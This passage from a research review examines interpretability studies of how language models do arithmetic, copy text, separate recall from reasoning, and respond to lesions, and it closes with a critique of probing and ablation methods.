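|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle would be enough on its own if the model's activity were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the ten-step circle, so the smaller circles can correct small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this is why models use circles. When they added GPT-J's numbers along the straight line that best fitted them, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% of the same sums right.

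To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, they replaced its activity at the first number with values calculated from the size and the four angles. At the best layer, the calculated values were 86% as effective as the real activity at restoring the right answer. Modelling the most important 1% of neurons as combinations of waves gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

They could not find the rotation itself. The model could perform it with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation. Their explanation also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, even though it was by far the best at addition. They think Llama3.1-8B probably uses other methods as well.

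GPT-J's mistakes support the idea of circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. The low answers were not significantly more common when the sum required a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as their cause. An error on the large circle alone would leave the last digit correct, as it is in these answers. It is not obvious why a table of memorised sums would produce errors of exactly 10.

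### Rough size and exact last digit

A third explanation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic. In 2025, researchers there trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They used it to trace how the model adds 36 and 59:

1. Some features respond to the approximate sizes of the numbers and activate a feature for answers near 92.
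2. At the same time, other features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate a feature for answers ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results into 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The link from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. A model needs only 100 such entries to cover every pair of last digits. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, it helped the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

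Such entries have a mathematical explanation. An ordinary neuron adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two totals contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the neuron must also be active for at least one of those. It therefore cannot respond to every way of making 5 and nothing else. Several neurons first have to respond to particular combinations, and a later layer can then group the combinations that give the same result.

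The researchers also suppressed parts of each path. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model output 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not disrupt the last-digit path. Together, these results show a double dissociation between two parts of one calculation rather than between memory and a rule.

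The interventions were strong, because the researchers reversed features instead of just switching them off. The answer 98 is what adding 9 and 9 would suggest, but suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 and 6. The imitation network also had an error of about 22% in reproducing the MLP layers' output, so it may have missed part of the process. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the algorithm it had used.

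### How the explanations fit together

These explanations overlap a good deal. For example, a neuron that is active for every answer ending in 5 counts as a heuristic, and it also marks one position on the ten-step circle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this connection in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into groups by how often their activity repeats as the answer increases. Each group computes the answer's position on a different circle. The same neurons would look like separate heuristics if studied individually and like rotation if studied in groups.

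Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have rotated around that instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

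Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the format of a problem matters. Llama-3.2-1B got 21% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols and 73% in Python code. But in three Llama models, many of the most important neurons were the same for symbols, code and word problems. The researchers took problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

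However, the activity they copied may already have contained the answer, because a probe could read it at the final token from the middle layers onwards. The experiment shows that the formats share the neurons that deliver the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the whole calculation. Elhelo and colleagues found that some components for recalling facts were specific to one format, but their formats called for different kinds of answer, whereas Naganna and colleagues' formats all required the same number.

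Other models may add differently. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), wave-like representations of numbers appear across language models, but models trained from scratch on addition can solve single-token sums in several ways. Which representation they learn depends partly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

### Longer numbers and the carry

A model that writes an answer one piece at a time cannot rely on a single set of circles for the whole number. To add 47 and 38 digit by digit, it has to compute the carry from 7 + 8 before it can write the 8 of 85. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes language models for the carry and for the sum of each pair of digits, and traces most errors to the carry. A digit that is 1 too low suggests a missing carry, and one that is 1 too high suggests an extra one. GPT-J's errors of 10 had a different cause, perhaps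 because it handles each two-digit number as a single token.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows that a small transformer trained only on multiplication can learn to represent the carry explicitly if the problems are written in a helpful format. The paper suggests that large models rely on heuristics because their training text never required systematic carrying. If so, the heuristics may reflect a model's training more than the limits of what transformers can learn.

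### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the circuits for ten tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B:

- **Calculation:** expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3", the same expressions in words, and word problems.
- **Expressions without calculation:** turning symbols into words, turning words into symbols, and saying which part of an expression to calculate first.
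- **Language:** finding the main word of a phrase, choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she" after a name, and naming the category that roses belong to.

They first measured how many connections two circuits shared:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

They then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. They ran the model on a problem from the second task but let only the first task's circuit work normally. Every other connection carried activity from a similar problem with a different answer.

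cross-task faithfulness = (score with the borrowed circuit − score on the altered problem) / (normal score − score on the altered problem)

A result of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing useful.

The circuits generally overlapped little, but those for calculating in symbols and in words were relatively similar. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words were less alike, even though the expression was the same, so the required ability mattered more than the symbols. Circuits for choosing "is" or "are", choosing a pronoun and naming a category tended to work on one another's tasks, but language circuits worked poorly on arithmetic tasks, and vice versa. Even the circuits for analysing the structure of a sentence and of an arithmetic expression could not replace each other.

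This resembles findings in people, since some patients with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic. The grouping was fairly stable across the five models, though not identical. Some details depended on circuit size. When Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of connections for every task, Llama's circuit for spelling out expressions could also calculate reasonably well, but this effect was weaker when they kept only as many connections as each task needed. The word problems add little evidence, because the models got only 11–37% of them right.

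These results separate language from arithmetic, but they do not separate storage from rules. The tasks leave one of the four combinations empty:

| | Answer follows a general pattern | Answer has to be stored |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "The keys on the cabinet **are**" | "Roses and other **flowers**" |
| Arithmetic | "2 * 1 + 3 is **5**" | No task |

The circuit for "are" resembled the one for "flowers" more than the one for calculation. The reverse should be true if the models were organised mainly by storage and rules. This suggests that subject matter is more important than that division, in line with what Han and colleagues found when they disrupted neurons for different tasks. The evidence is modest, though, because choosing "are" also requires stored knowledge about the word "keys".

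If an experiment finds that a model handles capital cities and sums through separate routes, a serious rival explanation is that the routes are split by subject rather than by whether the task needs memory or a rule. A task such as reciting the digits of pi would help to tell these explanations apart, because it involves numbers but depends on memory.

### Stored fragments that work together

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" for arithmetic. But the heuristics the models do use, taken together, fit the usual definition of a rule, because they can give correct answers to sums the model has not been trained on. They resemble the many graded rules in Albright and Hayes's model of the past tense in this respect.

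People combine memory and rules too. To add 36 and 59 by the school method, a child has to remember that 6 + 9 is 15 and know to carry the 1, so it would make little sense to ask whether the answer came from memory or from a rule. With a hundred remembered sums and a procedure for carrying, a child can add numbers of any length.

"Rule" and "memory" remain useful for describing answers, since a model either could or could not have worked out a particular answer without having seen it. They are less useful for describing a model's components, which differ by degree in how many answers they help produce. A memorised sum is used for only one of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The entry for the digits 6 and 9 is used for 200, counting both orders, and an attention head that copies the first number is used for all of them. Damage to a component used for an intermediate number of sums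 would impair some sums and spare others, without removing either memory or the rule as a whole.

Arithmetic also has no exceptions, so it cannot show how a model stops a rule from producing "goed". The questions about months are closer to language, because the model has to remember which number goes with which name. Feucht and colleagues examined questions that Llama got wrong, such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When they copied the relevant activity from these questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June. The general calculation and the stored association are successive steps towards one answer, whereas dual-route theory treats memory and the rule as alternative ways of reaching it.

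## Knock-out experiments that claim a double dissociation

Two papers report double dissociations inside language models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that models have two ways of copying text. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports separate circuits for recalling facts and for reasoning. Such circuits would be much closer to a split between facts and rules, but the experiment is too small and too loosely controlled to establish that they exist.

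### Copying token by token or word by word

Psychologists have a dual-route theory of reading as well as one of the past tense. Readers can turn letters into sounds by rule, which works even for words they have never seen, or they can recognise a familiar word as a whole. Some patients seem to have lost the first ability, a condition known as deep dyslexia. In a case from the 1960s, a man with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could reach the meanings of words without being able to sound them out. Feucht and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that people with surface dyslexia have the opposite problem and cannot read a word without sounding it out.

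Feucht and colleagues suspected that language models copy text in two similar ways. Researchers already knew about one of them, which uses induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat the token that followed it. For example, if "waxwing" has already appeared as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", an induction head will promote "ax" when "w" appears again. This method can reproduce any string, including nonsense, but it is less suited to translation because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens.

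To look for heads that carry a whole word, they used activation patching:

1. They wrote a line of random tokens ending in a term of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and began a second line with the same random tokens.
2. They made an altered prompt by replacing the first line with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy.
3. They ran the altered prompt but gave one attention head its activity from the original prompt, at the last token before the word.
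4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" at the next step, after "w".

A head that copies only the next token (a "token head") would help the model predict "w" but not "ax". A head that helps with "ax" probably carries information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call these "concept induction heads", shortened here to "word heads". To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

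They scored every head in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Few heads did well on both tests. The two types also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its word heads to "ane". The word heads' attention to the last token fits the usual account of factual recall, in which a model gathers information about a name at the name's last token. Across all the heads in this model, the correlation between copying score and the expected attention pattern was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for word copying.

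Single heads had tiny effects. The strongest word head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the later token by only about a tenth of a percentage point, roughly ten times as much as the next strongest. The scores were useful for ranking heads, but only removing many heads together could show whether they mattered.

### What the model loses without each set of heads

Feucht and colleagues removed the highest-ranked heads of each type by replacing their output with its average value. They gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. One copying task used random tokens instead of words. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

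| Task | Token heads removed | Word heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Largely unaffected | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
| Capitalising English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |

The first two rows are a clear double dissociation. Plaut's reading network showed that opposite losses do not prove two mechanisms, but here the attention patterns give separate evidence of what each set of heads does. Feucht and colleagues also chose the heads using a different task, so they did not select them for producing this pattern when removed.

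The model could still copy English words after losing either set of heads, presumably because each set can do it alone. A researcher who tested only English words might have concluded that neither set matters for copying. Backup paths cause the same problem in studies of factual recall.

After losing its top 32 token heads, about 3% of its heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it should have copied exactly. It changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved phrases around. Llama-3-8B replaced a short Python loop with a one-line command that does the same thing. These errors resemble that of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot". But Llama-3-8B was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code still did the same job as the original, so the meaning often survives only approximately.

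Another experiment tested what information the word heads carry. The researchers took the output of the top 80 word heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had apparently carried the word's meaning without its language. Other heads, called function vector heads, help determine which task the model performs. Moving their output from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. With some other language pairs, the same intervention failed to change the output language.

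Removing either the word heads or the function vector heads lowers translation accuracy, so ablation alone would have made the two sets look as if they did the same job. Patching showed that their jobs differ.

The dissociation was less clean in two of the other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing word heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also harmed translations, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the two types of copying might still be partly fused because the model was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Some of OLMo's word heads did act as token heads earlier in training. The separation was also weaker in Llama-2-7B for single-token words, for which copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

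These experiments are good evidence that a model trained to predict text can develop two routes to the same output. They do not show that one route is for facts and the other for rules, because both sets of heads copy material from the prompt. Token copying is more rule-like, since it works on strings that were not in the training data. Word copying depends on stored knowledge, because a model must have learned that "neige" means "snow" to translate it. But the word heads seem to carry that meaning from one position to another, and the experiments did not find where the model stores its vocabulary. Removing these heads may therefore block the transfer of a stored meaning without erasing it.

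### A claim of separate circuits for recall and reasoning

Fartale and colleagues directly studied the difference between remembering something and working it out. They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. In one reasoning question, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and has to say which continent Paris is in. They also used puzzles like those in linguistics olympiads, in which a solver has to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences.

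They recorded the model's activity at the last token of each prompt and looked for layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of question. They then disabled the components associated with each kind:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

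Even taken at face value, this would show only that some parts of the model matter more for recall than others, because the model kept most of its recall when the "recall circuit" was knocked out.

The question sets are also too small to provide strong evidence. With 30 questions of each kind, a loss of 14% or 15% is four or five answers. If five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, and with four answers it would be 0.13. A change of 2% is less than one answer, so the figures must be averages over several runs or come from a finer score than right or wrong. Fartale and colleagues do not say which, or how accurate the model was before the damage.

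The abstract describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral model families. However, the methods section names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the only model used for the analysis, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The paper therefore contains no evidence that the pattern holds outside the Qwen family.

Their account of the layers does not fit their own results well either. They conclude that early layers support recall and later ones support reasoning. But when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the prompts, these were the layers that came out consistently:

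| Layers | Role in their written account | Consistently specialised for recall | Consistently specialised for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Recall | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 7–16 | Mixed | 8 to 15 | None |
| 17–27 | Reasoning | 17, 19, 25 | 18 |

Two of the three reasoning layers come before all the recall layers, and the last part of the model has more recall layers than reasoning layers. It is also unclear how much of the model was disabled. Zeroing all 15 recall layers would remove more than half of the model, which should do far more damage than a 15% loss of recall.

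The two sets of questions differ in length, format and whether the prompt supplies the answer, which could explain why as many as 74% of the attention heads showed a significant preference for one kind of question. Fartale and colleagues describe the sets as equal in length and difficulty, but the recall question about France has 6 words and the reasoning question has 17. The reasoning question also contains its own answer, "Europe", so a model could copy it or simply remember that Paris is in Europe.

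### Larger studies of early and late layers

Larger studies give some support to the idea that models handle knowledge in early layers and reasoning in later ones. The division looks much clearer on some tests than on others.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from several open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered scores by up to 30 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and by up to 80 points on a task that required looking up the value paired with a key. Removing a later layer made almost no difference to either score. Performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended much more on middle and late layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing a single layer could lower the score by more than 50 points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among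 the most important.

However, Song and colleagues scored these tasks differently. For common sense and lookup, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers. For GSM8K, the model had to write out a solution. They found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, only the early layers seemed important when they compared probabilities, but middle and late layers also mattered when the model wrote its answers to the same questions. Part of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning may therefore be a difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

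MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, allows a fairer comparison with HellaSwag because Song and colleagues scored both by comparing probabilities. Damage to the middle layers affected MathQA more than HellaSwag, but damage to any single layer lowered scores by no more than about 8 points. This is some evidence for a difference in depth, but the difference is much smaller than the GSM8K results suggest.

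Reasoning did not always depend on late layers either. When Llama-3.1-8B solved GSM8K problems step by step, its early and middle layers mattered most. A version of the same model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model was slightly less sensitive than the original to losing its deeper layers. Layer 35 of Qwen3-8B is the last layer before the output, so removing it might spoil any long text, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

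In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) separated knowledge from reasoning by changing the instructions. They asked 15 models to answer questions with a single letter, then again after reasoning in writing. They counted accuracy on the quick answers as knowledge and any improvement from writing as reasoning. On average, writing raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science. The division between subjects is plausible, but quick answers do not always come from memory, since models can work out a sum they have not memorised without writing any steps.

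For two of the models, Yang and colleagues also compared each layer's activity under the two instructions. The early layers stayed similar and the later ones diverged, which they interpreted as knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the last layers should differ between a model about to write a single letter and one about to write an essay, even if knowledge and reasoning aren't split between layers. Because they removed nothing in this comparison, they could not show that later layers are needed for reasoning or that earlier ones are enough for knowledge.

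*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study that used the same Qwen model as Fartale and colleagues and some of the same measurements. It recorded the model's activity on 24 sets of test questions. The sets differed clearly in how many values in the lowest layers were close to zero, but adding the same ending, "Answer:", to every prompt shrank the differences and changed the order of the sets considerably. With or without this ending, knowledge tests and reasoning tests did not differ significantly. This makes the activity differences that Fartale and colleagues measured at the last token harder to trust, because their recall and reasoning prompts differed in wording.

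Wang and colleagues found a more robust difference with probes. On two tests of scientific and medical knowledge, a probe could often identify the right option before the model began to answer. On tests of logic and mathematics, it did little better than always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen, where it did somewhat better. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions between the two kinds of test. A simple explanation is that a model can retrieve a stored answer immediately but has to work out others as it writes. One mechanism could produce this difference in timing as easily as two. Wang and colleagues removed no components and make no causal claim.

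### Damage that produces symptoms of aphasia

Several studies from 2026 damage language models and score the results with tests based on assessments for aphasia. They examine whether different parts of a model support different aspects of language, but they do not compare stored items with rules.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time, in five models with about one billion parameters each. They collected 112,426 responses and had another language model check each one for symptoms such as missing word endings or unclear meaning. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. MLP damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage led to relatively more halting speech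 and sound-like errors.

This difference was reliable but small. Across all symptoms combined, the two profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart, or about 8 when the researchers removed a whole table of weights. Both kinds of damage caused every broad type of problem, so the result fits parts that contribute in different proportions much better than parts with separate functions. In a model with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

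One symptom, the loss of endings such as "-ed", resembles the aphasic patient FCL's difficulty with regular verbs. This loss was most common after damage to the earliest layers. Roll and colleagues did not score regular and irregular verbs separately, so the loss could reflect damage to a rule for endings or a more general problem with processing words.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia, a fluent type. They looked for the attention heads whose removal made a model retell Cinderella in one style or the other. They ranked the heads by their individual effects, removed more and more of them until the classifier recognised the target type in the retelling, then restored any whose removal wasn't needed.

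The search usually succeeded, but the two sets of heads overlapped heavily. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that in a typical case, 54% of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one. Overall, the overlap was three times what chance would produce. When removing heads made a story more Broca-like, it nearly always made the story more Wernicke-like as well.

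The damage was also less specific than it first appeared. When the researchers gave the damaged models other prompts, the classifier recognised the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, although the models' language was still generally impaired. The search had found heads whose removal gave the desired result on one story. This could happen in any ablation study that selects components and measures the damage on the same prompts.

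Adding a direction to the model's activity carried over better to new prompts. The researchers calculated each direction as the difference between the model's average activity on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts. On the new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in almost two-thirds of the answers that weren't just garbled. But the directions for the two types were also very similar, so they mostly captured what the types had in common.

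### How closely damaged models resemble patients

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that damaged models closely resemble people with aphasia. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified the components that contributed most to learning each style. Disabling those components in the original models lowered scores on a clinical aphasia test more systematically than disabling the same number at random. But their main outcome was a total score, which measures the severity of an impairment better than its type.

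The most striking match comes from Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images, and asked it to name the pictures in a standard clinical test. They sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, related words such as "moth" for "butterfly", and invented words. They counted a category as matched if the model's total differed from the patient's by no more than patients' own scores vary between sittings. For 79.5% of 278 patients, they found a form of damage that matched all seven categories, and for 97.8%, one that matched at least six.

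Roll and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared their damaged models with 6,000 speech samples from people with aphasia and healthy speakers. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples but only 14.4% of the models' responses, while the models got stuck repeating themselves four times as often. Patients' symptoms tended to occur in familiar combinations. In a smaller set of texts scored by clinicians, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 from models. Some of the repetition occurred because the models always chose the most probable next token, but the human and model profiles differed in other ways.

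These findings can both be true. Yang and colleagues searched 4,000 forms of damage for one that matched each patient on a task with one-word answers, whereas Roll and colleagues examined what damage typically does to longer text. A model could behave like a particular patient after carefully chosen damage and still break down unlike a human after most other damage. A match found this way is also weak evidence that the patient and the model share a mechanism, because very different systems can make the same number of each kind of error.

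As a stricter test, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, examined whether LLaVA and 88 patients made errors on the same pictures, using a set of 175. They predicted that errors of meaning would overlap, because both the model and the patients must choose among words with related meanings. They did not expect overlap for errors such as "mat" for "cat". These arise when a speaker assembles the sounds of a word, a step LLaVA lacks because it produces written tokens.

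The results largely agreed. The correlation between patients and model was between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of eight categories of response, including errors of meaning. It was 0.11 for real words that merely sound like the target and 0.08 for invented words unlike the target, and neither was significant. The division was imperfect, because invented words that did sound like the target were among the six categories that matched. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about those.

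## What probing and ablation would have to show

The searches for aphasia in damaged models show how ablation can mislead. Removing the chosen attention heads produced the intended symptoms on one story but hardly ever on other prompts. It also did much wider harm. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that the damaged models got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. A search for the parts that store irregular verbs could similarly find parts that matter only to a few test items, or parts that matter to everything the model does.

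### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a probe can tell irregular verbs from regular ones with 97% accuracy. The model may represent the distinction, or the probe may have learned it on its own. A model's activity at a word usually identifies that word, so a powerful probe could memorise a list of irregular verbs even if the model treated all verbs alike.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about the language explains these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

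selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on random labels

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's 97.3% accuracy means little, since it did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first.

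Random labels are an imperfect check on probes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe's own learning.

A probe that classifies verbs as regular or irregular is better tested on verbs left out of its training, whose labels it cannot have memorised. But many irregular verbs belong to families, so a probe trained on "drink" might classify "sink" correctly from its sound. Most irregular verbs are also common, so a probe that detects frequency would get many others right. Researchers should therefore leave out whole families, and compare the probe with one trained on labels shuffled among verbs of similar frequency and length.

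*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control. Its probes predict whether activity copied from one point in a model's written reasoning will let the model answer correctly immediately. Activity from earlier points worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among examples from the same position controlled for this, and all 50 main probes still did better than their controls.

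### One direction for reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make one of the boldest claims about stored answers and worked-out ones. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of questions that call for reasoning, such as a sum, and of questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the United States. Then they calculated:

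direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

This one direction separated the two kinds of question in every model, across several subjects and in more than one language. The separation was a matter of degree. GPT-4o scored exam questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and these scores correlated at 0.84 with the questions' positions along the direction in Llama 3. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell near the middle.

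Hong and colleagues also changed the models' activity, adding some of the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting some on memory questions. In Gemma 2, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on exam questions labelled as reasoning, and from 37.5% to 50.1% on those labelled as memory. The gains were much smaller on tests that isolate each ability better. Across the four models, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and by 0.8 to 4.1 points on the word problems in GSM8K.

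A more persuasive result in the paper uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of problems made by changing the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Weakening the direction harmed performance on these variants more than on the originals, some of which the models may have memorised. Both sets cover the same subject matter, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. But the direction could still be a signal that a problem needs working out, which would affect how the model answers without being a separate mechanism for answering.

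In August 2026, Nabi, in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of the separation might come from wording. Nabi used a small Qwen model and 400 questions, half from mathematics tests and half from factual quizzes. In an early comparison, the length of the question alone had identified its type 96.5% of the time. Nabi therefore matched the two groups for length and compared several classifiers:

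| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direction in the model's activity | 99.75% |
| All 1,024 dimensions of the activity | 99.75% |
| The words in the question, without the model | 96.0% |
| The length of the question | 64.75% |
| All dimensions, trained on random labels | 48.75% |

One direction was as good as the full probe, which supports Hong and colleagues' basic finding. But a simple count of words, weighted by how distinctive they are, misclassified only 16 of the 400 questions, compared with one for the direction. The direction also worked almost perfectly in the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Its success may therefore mostly reflect the different words used in mathematics and quiz questions. The random-label control could not reveal this problem because it tests only whether the probe is memorising.

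Nabi then examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The best direction had turned by about 63° on average, but a direction recalculated for this version still classified 99.5% of the questions correctly. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore be the wrong one to remove from the next. Nabi did not intervene in either version and makes no claim about what the model uses.

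### How much damage, and compared with what

Ablation tests what a model uses, but any large enough ablation will impair something. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares a model with selected weights removed to the intact model and to one with random weights removed. It also spreads the selected weights across layers so the result does not depend on destroying one critical layer.

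Removing the same number of weights does not guarantee the same amount of damage. When Roll and colleagues removed 3.8 million attention weights from a Gemma model, its responses were about a tenth as long as when they removed the same number of weights at random. The random removal did so little damage that almost any symptom would have looked specific to the attention weights. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They tried 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and kept the 16 that best matched their target set in depth, harm to the task and change to the model's output. For verbs, removing a random set should at least make ordinary text as hard for the model to predict as removing the chosen set does.

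Researchers also need to vary the amount of damage, which standard methods leave to chance, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 after a true statement and 3 after the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither. One can measure any replacement value on this scale:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

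After the true statement, leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of +1, setting it to 4 gives 0, and setting it to 3 gives −1. Setting it to zero, a common form of ablation, gives −4, which removes the signal for "true" but also pushes the neuron four times as far towards "false" as a real false statement would. The average value is usually close to neutral, but not for every pair of statements.

In four models, Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two important neurons and measured the effect on components in later layers. The effects were roughly linear between doses of +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. Weakening the parts that seem to store irregular verbs, in several steps within the normal range, would therefore be safer than deleting them in one step.

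### Backup components

Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this during factual recall in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another then had a larger effect on the answer than before.

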